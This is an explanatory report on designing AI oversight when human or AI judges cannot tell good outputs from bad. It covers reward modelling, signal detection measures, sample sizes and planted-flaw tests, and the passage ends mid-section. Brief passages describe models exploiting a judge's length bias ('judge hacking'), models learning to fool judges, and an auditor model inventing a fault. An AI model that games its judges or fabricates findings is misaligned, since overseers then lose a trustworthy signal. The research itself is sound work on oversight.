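# Designing oversight that still works when human judges perform at chance

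## What a judge at chance can and cannot tell you

Developers check what their AI systems produce before relying on it. In the simplest setup, a model produces work (an answer, a program, a summary of a medical paper) and a judge approves or rejects it. The judge may be a person or another model that the developer trusts. The verdict can decide whether the work, or the model that produced it, goes into use. It can also serve as a reward in training, which makes the model more likely to produce the kind of work the judge approved. Both uses only make sense if the judge approves good work more often than bad work.

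It gets harder to assume that a judge can tell good work from bad as models take on tasks their judges could not do themselves. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a judge who cannot tell from reading a model's code whether it will run. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let judges supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The limiting case is a judge whose verdict has no connection to quality.

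### How verdicts become training

The standard way to train on human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which clip they preferred. They fitted a second neural network, the reward model, to predict these choices, and trained the agent to score well with the reward model. Developers of language models follow the same recipe with pairs of written responses, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey of the field. The usual reward model gives each response a score r and assumes that

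P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Training the reward model means finding the scores that best explain the judges' choices. If judges pick the better response exactly half the time, their choices provide no basis for scoring better responses above worse ones.

Christiano and colleagues built their method for tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want, even if they cannot demonstrate it. They assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random, but this allows only for occasional mistakes by judges who can usually recognise that behaviour.

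Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces the human judge with a model. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave a model about ten written principles and had it choose the less harmful of two responses, while people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. Using a model is much cheaper than hiring people, but an AI judge can perform at chance just as a human can.

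### A definition that does not mention 50%

Suppose each output is either good or bad, and that there is a fact about which it is (the *ground truth*), even if the judge has no access to it. A judge is *at chance* when

P(approve | good) = P(approve | bad).

When a judge performs at chance, the share of flawed outputs they reject (the *catch rate*) equals the share of sound outputs they reject (the *false alarm rate*).

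A coin flip satisfies this, but so do many judges who look nothing like a coin flip. Take 1,000 outputs, 900 of them sound and 100 flawed, and a judge who approves 90% of each kind. The judge approves 810 sound outputs and rejects 10 flawed ones, so 820 of the 1,000 verdicts are correct. An accuracy of 82% sounds respectable. Yet of the 900 outputs the judge approved, 810 are sound, which is 90%, and of the 100 the judge rejected, 90 are sound, which is also 90%. Someone who knew only that nine in ten outputs were sound learns nothing more from an approval or a rejection. Bayes' rule gives the same result in general:

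P(good | approve) = P(good) × P(approve | good) / P(approve),

and when the judge is at chance the last two terms cancel. Accuracy of 50% is a reliable sign of a judge at chance only when half the outputs are good, or when the task is to pick the better of two.

A judge can be perfectly consistent and still perform at chance. If several judges approve every long answer and reject every short one, they will agree on every verdict. But if length is unrelated to quality in that set of outputs, they are all at chance. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that any of them can tell good answers from bad. A reward model fitted to their verdicts will learn to reward length, and the model trained with it may then exploit that preference (*judge hacking*).

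### Why later processing does not help

Combining the verdicts of several judges on the same output doesn't help if each judge is at chance and errs independently of the others. Any pattern of approvals and rejections is then exactly as probable for a good output as for a bad one. A majority vote, a weighted average or a neural network fitted to the verdicts has only that pattern as input, so its result is also equally probable in both cases. This is an instance of the data processing inequality from information theory, by which no computation on a signal can add information about its source.

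The argument covers only the verdicts. If judges take longer over bad outputs, or are less sure of their wrong verdicts, then their response times and stated confidence could be informative even where the verdicts are not. AISI's agenda includes the question of whether weighting verdicts by confidence improves training. The argument also depends on the independence condition. Two judges who always agreed on good outputs and disagreed on half the bad ones would be informative as a pair even if each were at chance alone, though it would be odd to count on finding such a pair.

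A more common complication is that a score of 50% can average above-chance accuracy on some tasks with below-chance accuracy on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that competence depends on the class of tasks. A person may be right more often than wrong about guilt and innocence in general, but wrong more often than right when an honest-seeming witness is lying. Similarly, a judge who is right on 60% of one half of the outputs and 40% of the other half scores 50% overall. If the developer can separate the halves beforehand, for instance by subject, that new information makes the verdicts usable again.

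### What more judges buy

Adding more judges helps a great deal when each is even slightly better than chance. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 shows that if voters err independently and each is right with the same probability p, above one half, then a majority is more likely to be right the more voters there are, and its reliability approaches certainty. In the table below, p is the judge's accuracy on good and bad outputs alike, so the gap between the catch rate and the false alarm rate is 2p − 1.

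| Accuracy of each judge (p) | Chance that a majority of 101 is right | Labels needed per output, 1/(2p − 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 84% | 100 |
| 51% | 58% | 2,500 |
| 50% | 50% | no finite number |
| 45% | 16% | 100, if someone knows to reverse the verdicts |

The last column comes from counting each correct verdict as +1 and each wrong one as −1. One verdict then has an average of 2p − 1 and, for p near one half, a standard deviation of about 1. The sum of n independent verdicts has an average of n(2p − 1) and a standard deviation of about √n. The average equals the standard deviation when n reaches 1/(2p − 1)², and the majority is then right about 84% of the time, whatever the value of p. Reaching about 98% takes four times as many labels, which is 400 at 55% accuracy and 10,000 at 51%. Halving the judge's margin over chance therefore quadruples the number of labels needed, and that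 number grows without limit as the margin approaches zero.

All of this depends on the judges' errors being independent. Judges who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes because they share evidence, training and habits of thought. A hundred judges with the same blind spot may be little more accurate together than one judge alone.

The table also assumes that all the judges are equally good. A crowd of mixed reliability can need far fewer labels at the same average accuracy. In *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, Karger, Oh and Shah (2011) found that the labels needed per item grow as 1/q, where q is the average of (2p − 1)² over the crowd. Consider two crowds with an average accuracy of 55%. If everyone is right 55% of the time, q is 0.01 and each item needs on the order of 100 labels. If one judge in ten is always right and the other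 nine guess, q is 0.1 and each item needs on the order of 10. Their algorithm achieves this by comparing each worker's answers with everyone else's and giving more weight to the reliable workers. Majority voting, which weights all answers equally, can need on the order of 1/q² labels, or 100 for the mixed crowd.

For comparison, they also hired 28 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to say which of two colours was closer to a third. They estimated q at about 0.175, the value for a crowd in which everyone is right about 71% of the time.

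They also proved that, if the employer cannot rehire good workers, no method can beat the 1/q rate by more than a constant factor against the worst-case crowd. This holds even for methods that choose each question based on earlier answers. When every judge has a one-half chance of being right, q is zero, and their answers contain no information for a better algorithm to use.

The same factor appears in model training. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, analysed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They assumed that each preference label is flipped at random with probability ε, below one half, and designed a loss function that corrects for the flips on average. Their bound on how far the trained model falls short of the best one is proportional to (1/(1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n), where n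 is the number of labelled pairs and d the number of parameters. Since ε is 1 − p, matching the bound for clean labels takes 1/(2p − 1)² times as many pairs. With 45% of labels flipped, that is a hundred times as many, and at 50% the guarantee disappears. Real judges rarely err at random like this, so the figure is best read as the extra data needed to offset random noise alone.

### Weak, at chance, or below chance

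A developer who hears that the judges "aren't very good" could be facing any of three situations.

When judges are weak but above chance, a developer can compensate by collecting more labels or weighting them better. This costs money, perhaps a lot, but combining more labels improves accuracy as long as the judges' errors are reasonably independent.

When judges perform at chance, a second or even a tenth opinion leaves the developer as uncertain as before. I think this is the easiest case to misread, because the verdicts look the same as they would if the judges were merely weak.

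Judges who are systematically below chance prefer the bad outputs, and adding more votes makes the majority less accurate. If 101 judges are each right 45% of the time, their majority is right only 16% of the time. In principle their verdicts are still informative, because a developer who knows that the judges are reliably wrong can reverse them. But Karger and colleagues point out that a crowd of good judges looking at one set of true answers produces the same data as a crowd of equally bad judges looking at the opposite set. To tell the two apart, the developer needs at least some outputs whose ground truth is known from elsewhere. Even then, training on reversed verdicts is risky. Judges may prefer polished wrong answers to clumsy right ones and still reject clumsy wrong answers, so a model rewarded for rejection could learn to produce clumsy wrong answers.

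Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that AI safety research is full of tasks that lack clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists supposed light to travel through. Polling more physicists in 1880 would not have corrected the error, because theyAL shared it. AI judges may be more prone to this kind of failure than people are. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) characterises AI feedback as low in noise and high in bias, and human feedback as the opposite. Averaging removes noise but not bias. The comparison probably understates human bias when the outputs contain subtle errors, since whatever makes one careful reader miss a flaw will tend to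 make the next reader miss it too.

A judge can also move from one condition to another when the outputs change, even if the judge does not. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) proposes a scheme in which a cheap auditor model screens answers and sends the suspicious ones to a judge, along with a random sample of the others. The paper warns that the judge's accuracy on the selected answers can differ from their overall accuracy, and that both can drift as the models adapt. A judge who once scored 60% on ordinary outputs may now be at chance on the answers the auditor sends.

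### Two ways out

If a judge's verdict on an output carries no information, a developer can either ask the judge a different question or stop relying on the judge's opinion of the output.

Asking a different question works when the judge can answer it and the answer bears on the original question. Someone who has no idea whether a forty-page proof is correct may well be able to tell whether line 12 follows from line 11. AISI likewise describes scalable oversight as reducing hard problems to easier ones that humans can judge reliably. The simplest method is *decomposition*, which splits the work into parts. In a *debate*, two AI systems argue against each other and the judge decides who is right, ideally by examining a single disputed point. *Assistance* gives the judge AI-written critiques or evidence before the verdict. Each method depends on how well the judge can answer the new question.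 Bowkis and colleagues note that some of the parts will also be difficult to judge, but that splitting still helps as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. If the judge is at chance on the parts as well, the argument about later processing applies to them too, and no way of combining independent verdicts on the parts will help.

Developers can instead take the training signal from something other than the judge's opinion of the output. For mathematics and programming, they can often have a program check the answer or run the code, and reward the model on the result. Liu and colleagues point out that this works only where an objective check exists, and that even there the check usually captures a narrow notion of quality. A *consistency check* doesn't require a correct answer to compare against, because it tests whether several outputs agree with each other as logic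 or probability requires. Developers can also train the model on easier tasks, where judges do well, and hope that good performance carries over to the hard ones. Bowkis and colleagues note that nobody can directly measure whether it has carried over without being able to evaluate the hard tasks.

Replacing a human judge with an AI judge substitutes one opinion of the output for another, so it doesn't belong on either list by itself. The developer still has to find out whether the new judge approves good work more often than bad work.

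## How to test whether judges are at chance

To test whether judges are at chance, a developer needs to run an experiment on outputs whose quality it already knows. The developer prepares a sound version and a subtly flawed version of each output and shows them to judges who don't know which is which. The judges give a verdict and say how confident they are. The developer then compares how often they flag flawed versions with how often they flag sound ones.

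### Finding outputs with known answers

Ground truth is hardest to get on the tasks where judges are most likely to be at chance. One way around this is *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than most people but less capable than experts. Non-experts supervise the model without help from the experts, who score the result at the end. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of people with no clinical training who try to get reliable medical advice from a language model without consulting a clinician or the medical literature.

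Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version, using existing answer keys instead of experts. Their participants answered exam questions on specialist subjects, and questions about stories of about 5,000 words that they had five minutes to read. A time limit is an easy way to turn competent readers into non-experts, but a judge who hasn't read a text may fail differently from one who has read it and can't follow it.

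For longer pieces of reasoning, developers can use existing collections such as *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026), a set of five datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Each contains long worked solutions that experts have either validated or marked as flawed, in most cases with a note of what the error is. An experimenter can therefore check whether a judge found the actual flaw or rejected the solution for some other reason. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at saying whether a solution was flawed, but worse at saying what was wrong with it. The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right conclusion by faulty reasoning. Human experts identified the reference error in 26% of these and the best model in 40%, although the experts' low agreement suggests that some were ambiguous.

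### Building matched versions

The simplest way to make a flawed version is to change one thing in the sound version. The two then share a topic, length and style, so a preference for long or polished answers doesn't improve a judge's score. If the sound outputs came from a strong model and the flawed ones from a weak model, judges could score well by recognising the better writing. Editing can also leave traces that identify the flawed version, so it helps to make a harmless edit of similar size to the sound one.

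Varying the severity of the flaws shows where judges stop noticing them. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors at three levels of severity in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. A subtle mathematical error was a wrong sign on a minor term, and a blatant one gave an equation absurd physical dimensions. They kept a clean copy of each paper and spread the errors over three other copies, so no copy had more than four. Almost all the AI reviewers they tested caught more errors as severity rose. A judge whose catch rate is the same for subtle and blatant errors is probably reacting to something other than the flaws.

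The planted flaws should also affect whether the output is correct. In *FLAWS* (2025), a model identifies a paper's key claims and then writes errors that undermine them, instead of picking from a fixed list of error types. Afterwards, someone has to check that each planted flaw makes the output wrong and that the sound version has no flaw of its own. This check can rule out many examples. In FindTheFlaws, expert annotators marked only 222 of the 319 medical solutions as reliable enough to use.

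### Collecting the verdicts

Each judge should see the items in random order and only one version of each, with half the judges seeing the flawed version. Nobody who deals with the judges should know which versions are flawed. Using equal numbers of sound and flawed outputs makes the best use of a limited number of verdicts, but the judges shouldn't know the proportion, since they might then aim to reject half.

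The judge's confidence and the location of the supposed flaw are worth recording along with the verdict. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) collected all three from five AI judges reviewing restaurant recommendations. Each of the 19 items had a correct version and a version that broke exactly one of the customer's requirements, both shown with the same customer reviews. When a judge rejected a flawed recommendation, it named the broken requirement 98% of the time, so these rejections were not lucky guesses.

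Reported confidence helped flag errors for some judges but not others. For gemma-3-27b, average reported confidence was 76 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a correct recommendation and 91 when it rightly accepted one, so a developer could send its less confident verdicts for a second review. For qwen3-next-80b, the two figures were 94.4 and 94.9, too close to be useful for this.

### Separating discrimination from leaning

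If 90% of outputs are good, a judge who approves everything is right 90% of the time without distinguishing good outputs from bad ones. Signal detection theory can be used to measure a judge's ability to tell them apart separately from the judge's overall tendency to approve or reject. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people looking for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

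The theory assumes that each output gives the judge an impression of how wrong it seems. Impressions of sound outputs vary around one average and impressions of flawed outputs around another, and the judge rejects whatever passes a certain threshold. The sensitivity index d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Both follow from the catch rate and the false alarm rate:

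d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A judge at chance has a d′ of zero. c is positive when a judge leans towards approval and negative when the judge leans towards rejection.

| Judge | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy if 90% are sound | Accuracy if 50% are sound | d′ | c |
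|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves 90% of each kind | 10% | 10% | 82% | 50% | 0 | 1.28 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Discerning but lenient | 30% | 5% | 88.5% | 62.5% | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Discerning but strict | 95% | 70% | 36.5% | 62.5% | 1.12 | −1.08 |

The lenient and strict judges distinguish sound outputs from flawed ones equally well, but when 90% of outputs are sound, the lenient judge is 88.5% accurate and the strict judge is 36.5% accurate. Both are less accurate than the judge who approves everything, who is right 90% of the time.

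Chen and colleagues observed a change of this kind when they varied how detailed an account the recommending assistant gave of its own checking. The AI judges' accuracy fell from 80% with no account to 70% with a detailed one, but d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.66, so the drop did not reflect a loss of ability. The judges still caught practically every error, while their false alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%. A developer looking only at accuracy might have looked for a more capable judge, when the existing one needed a higher threshold for flagging errors. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly criticizes studies of people working with AI, which usually report accuracy and how often people agree with the AI, and so miss shifts in the threshold.

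Other common scores have the same weakness as accuracy. Recchia and colleagues report F1, which here combines the share of approvals that were correct with the share of sound solutions that were approved. A judge who approved everything would score 0.44 on their medical set, where 62 of 222 solutions are sound, and 0.67 on their science set, where half are. An F1 of 0.6 would therefore be better than approving everything in medicine but worse in science.

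The measure d′ is undefined when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, so analysts usually add half a rejection to each group's count and one output to its total. This is harmless when the groups are the same size, but it can badly distort d′ when they aren't. A judge who approves all of 90 sound and 10 flawed outputs shows no discrimination, but the corrected rejection rates are 0.5/91 and 0.5/11, which give a d′ of 0.85.

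The formula also assumes that impressions of sound and flawed outputs vary equally, but according to *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time*, they often don't in detection experiments. Confidence ratings avoid this assumption. The analyst uses them to rank all outputs from "surely sound" to "surely flawed", then calculates how often a randomly chosen flawed output ranks above a randomly chosen sound one. This figure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), and 50% is chance.

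### One output at a time or two side by side

Instead of asking for a yes or no on each output, an experimenter can show the sound and flawed versions together and ask which is better. A general leaning towards approval then has no effect, because the judge must reject one of the two. (The judge may still favour the left-hand side, so the positions need randomising.)

The same judge will usually score higher on pairs than on single outputs. With a pair, the judge compares two impressions whose difference averages d′ with a standard deviation of √2, and so chooses correctly with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z. An unbiased judge of single outputs is right with probability Φ(d′/2). A judge who scores 55% on single outputs should therefore score about 57% on pairs. Detecting that 57% takes about 390 choices, half the number of single verdicts needed to detect the 55%, but the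 amount of reading is the same because each choice involves two outputs.

*Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* describes the choice between yes/no and side-by-side tests in perception research as a trade-off between statistical efficiency and dependence on the observer's criterion. For oversight, how the developer will use the verdicts matters more. Judges who approve or reject single outputs at work should take a yes/no test, because seeing matched versions side by side draws attention to the one line that differs, a clue they don't have when approving a single program. Side-by-side tests suit judges who supply preference pairs for training, although those pairs normally differ in many ways at once.

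### How many judgments

Suppose the experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting a judge whose true accuracy is p, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of independent judgments needed is

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)².

This comes to about 780 judgments for p = 55% and about 190 for p = 60%. In a yes/no test, half of the judgments should be on flawed outputs and half on sound ones.

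If judges score not significantly above chance on a small test, that doesn't show they are at chance. For example, a score of 54% on 100 judgments has a 95% confidence interval from 44% to 64%, so the judges could be at chance, slightly worse than chance, or good enough that a large panel of them would be very reliable.

Showing that judges are at chance requires an *equivalence test*. The experimenter decides beforehand how far from 50% their accuracy can be and still count as chance for practical purposes, say five points either way. The test is passed if the 90% confidence interval for their accuracy lies entirely between 45% and 55%. (Using the 90% interval amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each limit.) 100 judgments are too few to pass this test, because even a score of exactly 50% has an interval from 42% to 58%.

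| Distance from 50% | Judgments needed to detect it | Judgments needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 190 | 210 |
| 5 points | 780 | 860 |
| 2 points | 4,900 | 5,400 |

The last column gives an 80% chance of success if the judges really are at 50%. The right margin depends on what the developer would do with a weak signal. A developer who can afford thousands of labels per output may still want to know about a two-point advantage.

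Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, used a one-sided margin to test a new rule for deciding which AI-written answers about a database to show to users. They specified in advance that the accuracy of answers passed without a warning must not fall by more than two points. The 95% interval for the change ran from +0.3 to +3.4 points, entirely above the limit of −2 points.

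These numbers assume independent judgments, but verdicts on the same output are not independent. If m judges rate each item and their verdicts on it have a correlation of ρ, the total number of judgments needed is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten judges per item and a correlation of 0.2, the 780 judgments become about 2,200. Chen and colleagues had 4,551 judgments but only 19 items, so they calculated their uncertainty by item. Adding items usually helps more than adding verdicts on each item. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that a person's score on a practical test depends heavily on which tasks they get.

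### What an average can conceal

A score of 50% can be an average of good results on some items and below-chance results on others. In one set of debates about detective stories, judges' accuracy ranged from 29% to 72% depending on the story. A simple check is to have 20 judges choose between the two versions of each item. If they were all guessing, the items' scores would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. A much wider spread means that the judges are spotting the flaws in some items and being misled on others. The experimenter can then look for what the low-scoring items have in common, but should confirm any pattern on new items, because some grouping will always look striking after the fact.

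Individual judges can differ just as much. Bowman and colleagues found that one of the five participants who answered questions about the stories scored 89% without the model's help, compared with 49% for the other four. They left this person out of the results because someone who can already do the task can't stand in for a non-expert, though a developer looking for competent judges would want to hire that person.

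A judge's accuracy matters most on the cases where the AI is wrong, and a good average can hide poor accuracy there. A judge who always accepts the AI's answer is exactly as accurate as the AI but catches none of its errors. Peh and colleagues, who design tests of how well people work with AI, recommend measuring what the strategy requiring the least effort would score before using a test item. For a judge, that strategy is to approve everything. People can be far less accurate when the AI they're relying on is wrong, so a report should give the catch rate separately. It should also give the false alarm rate, because a judge can catch every flaw by rejecting everything.

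### A hundred planted errors

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) shows how much a planted-flaw test can reveal and what it misses when false alarms aren't counted. Litvak planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers, drawn from a list of 62 kinds of error, and ran the papers through AI models and two commercial reviewing tools between March and June 2026. A first set of errors was too easy, and to make the test harder Litvak had to delete information as well as insert mistakes. The best system caught 71 of the 100 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

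All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. For one of the seven, Litvak removed a paper's statements about pre-registration and about reporting all measures and exclusions, which left open the possibility that the researchers had tried many analyses and reported only the best. People may not share this weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports a different experiment, in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of each.

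Litvak did not measure false positives, so these catch rates are weak evidence that the systems can tell flawed passages from sound ones. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers and the worst made 125. Together, the eleven systems in the ranking made 3,641, or about 364 per paper, so some of the advantage of pooling could come from commenting on nearly everything. Models can also invent faults. Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted absurd phrases in academic papers and asked a model to find them, and it reported a "telepathic squirrel" that appeared in none of the documents.

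Zubeldia and colleagues counted false positives using their clean copies. For most of the systems they tested, fewer than 10% of the comments on clean papers were clearly wrong. The false alarm rate, however, is a share of sound outputs rather than of comments. Their own system made 106 comments on the 15 clean astrophysics papers, and only three of those comments were clearly false. But if a developer treated any comment as grounds for rejection, the system might reject nearly every clean paper, and its d′ as a judge of whole papers could be close to zero.

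### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

A planted flaw is useful only if judges respond to it roughly as they would to a real one. Venkat and Anjali compared the two by planting eight kinds of error in correct database answers. An automated score withheld 70% to 100% of the altered answers, depending on the kind of error, but only 44% of the model's own wrong answers. It also withheld 36% of the model's correct answers. That gives a d′ of about 0.2 for real errors, compared with about 1.0 for one of the harder planted kinds, a wrong aggregate such as a sum in place of an average. Someone who tested only planted errors would have concluded that the score was a decent judge.

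People may find planted errors realistic even when the errors differ from real ones, so their opinion isn't a sufficient test. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators judged 84% of AI-written faulty programs to be students' work, and rated them more plausible than the students' real mistakes. But the AI's errors were mostly tidy, single faults in conditions and boundaries, while the students' were much more varied.

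A model that has learned to fool its judges could make still other kinds of errors. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the flaws they used may not match those of deceptive models. Litvak considered weighting each type of error by how common it is in real papers, but nobody knows those frequencies, and we can't estimate them from the errors reviewers catch if reviewers never catch some types.

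Planted flaws are better for identifying bad judges than for certifying good ones. If the planted flaws are easier to find than real ones, judges who miss them will probably miss real errors too, but judges who catch them may still be at chance on real errors. When real errors later come to light, for instance because a program fails in use, developers should report the catch rate for those errors alongside the rate for planted flaws.

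### Planting flaws as a running check

A single test also goes out of date as the models and their errors change, so developers can regularly mix outputs whose correctness they already know into the judges' ordinary work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies track the share of planted flaws that both their AI monitors and their human reviewers miss.

A test in which half the outputs are flawed can overstate how many flaws judges catch in work where flaws are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's screening work over nine months. None of the radiologists reported noticing. In the clinic, where cancer was rare, they missed 30% of the inserted cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the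 cases had cancer, they missed only 12%. People looking for something rare become less inclined to report it. The false alarm rate was also lower in the clinic (20% against 27%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

Planting errors may itself improve the catch rate. Airports project images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage, tell the screener afterwards, and use the results to decide who needs more training. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea with students looking for a letter T among Ls. Adding 50 known targets to 250 ordinary trials made the students better at finding the rare real ones. But when there were two kinds of target, the students improved mainly at finding the kind that was planted more often. So judges who get used to planted arithmetic errors may become no better at noticing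 a missing control group.

A running check needs outputs known to be sound as well as flawed ones, or the developer will mistake judges becoming more suspicious for judges becoming more skilled. With 50 planted flaws, an observed catch rate of 70% has a 95% interval from about 57% to 83%, so a drop in one month may be noise. Someone also has to keep a list of the planted flaws and remove them all before the outputs go into use, including those the judges approved.

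## What the discrimination experiments have found

Experiments on how people judge AI outputs test either whether they can tell that an AI made the output or whether they can tell that the output is sound. These abilities are separate, though poor results on authorship are easy to mistake for poor results on quality. A pharmacist can spot a dangerous dose in a message without knowing whether a colleague or a chatbot wrote it, while a reader who recognises a chatbot's typical wording may not know whether the dose is right.

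In oversight, the developer already knows that the model made every output. A perfect detector of AI authorship would give every output the same verdict, so it would perform at chance when judging quality. Authorship experiments are still useful because their ground truth is certain and they show what separates judges at chance from judges who do well on the same items.

### Did an AI make this?

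People recognise fewer AI-made images as the models improve. *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, reports that US adults identified about 71% of images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney, but 54% of those from models released since 2025. If 54% is the share of AI-made images they caught, we can't tell whether they were at chance without knowing how often they also call real photographs AI-made. Their d′ is zero if they do this for 54% of real photographs, but about 0.6 if they do it for only 30%, in which case a large panel of them could still be useful.

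In another image experiment, judges did clearly better than chance. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed about 287,000 judgments by more than 12,500 players of an online quiz and found that 62% were correct. That accuracy is weak, but if the players' errors were independent, a majority vote of 17 players would be right about 84% of the time. Whether people can spot AI images therefore depends on the images and the viewers.

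With text, a reader's experience can raise accuracy from chance to nearly perfect. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) collected readers' verdicts on whether a human or a language model had written each of 300 non-fiction articles, in five batches of 60. Half of each batch came from American newspapers and magazines. Language models wrote the other half to the same titles and subtitles, so readers could not use the topic to tell them apart. Readers were not told which of their verdicts were wrong.

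| Readers, first batch of 60 | AI articles called AI | Human articles called AI | d′ | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four who rarely or never used AI for writing | 57% | 52% | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| Five who often did | 93% | 4% | 3.2 | 4.4 |

Across the five batches, the majority verdict of the five frequent users was wrong on one of 300 articles. In the later batches, the researchers had used a model to disguise some articles by paraphrasing them or making them sound more human.

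The four inexperienced readers came closest to chance in these experiments, with 52.5% of their 240 verdicts correct. The 90% interval runs from about 47% to 58%, so they would narrowly fail a test of equivalence to chance with a margin of five points. They were nearly as confident as the experienced readers, so asking people how sure they were would have been a poor way to choose between the two groups.

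Experience seems to teach readers what AI writing is typically like. The inexperienced readers often noticed relevant features but drew the wrong conclusion from them. They took any unusual word as a sign of AI, while the frequent users knew which words the models overuse. The inexperienced readers also attributed run-on sentences to AI, although people write more of them, and a neutral tone, although a lot of formal human writing is neutral.

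Skill at detecting one model's articles may not carry over to another's. One frequent user relied heavily on vocabulary and had never used Claude. When the articles came from Claude instead of GPT-4o, this reader's catch rate fell from 97% to 80% and the false alarm rate rose from zero to 30%. Another frequent user caught 87% of GPT-4o's articles, but only 17% of those by a later model, o1-pro, and none of o1-pro's disguised ones. Neither failure showed up in the majority vote because the other readers didn't share them.

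### Experts judging AI-written proofs

Mathematical proofs test more directly whether experts can judge soundness. *The Open Proof Corpus* is a collection of over 5,000 proofs written by language models, of which human judges marked 43% as correct. According to *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025), a guide to using AI in mathematical research, the human judges were 90.4% accurate and the best model 85.4%. A judge who rejected every proof would be right only 57% of the time, so the human judges did far better than chance.

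The judges in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) also worked in good conditions. They didn't know which model had written a proof, had a reference solution where one existed, and followed written rules on how many gaps a correct proof could have. They could mark a verdict as uncertain but did so for fewer than 3% of proofs, so if about one verdict in ten was wrong, most of the wrong ones weren't marked. Because the labels come from people, the 90% figure also can't reflect errors that all the judges would miss.

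Experts agree less about what is wrong with a proof than about whether it reaches the right result. For *IMProofBench* (2025), a set of research-level proof problems, several mathematicians independently graded the answers to 18 questions. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the solution contained incorrect logic. Even that 66.7% could reflect chance, since two graders who each ticked "incorrect logic" at random for one solution in five would agree 68% of the time. These graders knew the questions less well than the specialists who normally grade them, so agreement among the specialists may be higher. Still, the result fits the low rate at which experts in the FindTheFlaws data identified the faulty step when the conclusion was right.

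At the research frontier, expert opinion is often the only ground truth. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) tested four AI systems on ten research problems, and at least two specialists refereed each of the 39 solutions. One system solved a problem on stochastic partial differential equations in a way that differed from the human solution and impressed the referees. This shows that specialists can assess such work and recognise an unfamiliar argument as good. The study can't show how many flaws the referees missed, because no one planted known flaws in the solutions.

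Medical advice looks harder to judge. Physicians missed most of the errors planted in the AI-drafted messages described earlier, but whether they performed at chance depends on how often they object to messages without errors.

### Judges who see a wrong AI answer

In the proof experiments, judges evaluated the AI's work. In many workplaces, judges also have their own task, such as making a diagnosis or assigning a grade, and see the AI's answer to it. In several experiments, researchers deliberately made that answer wrong.

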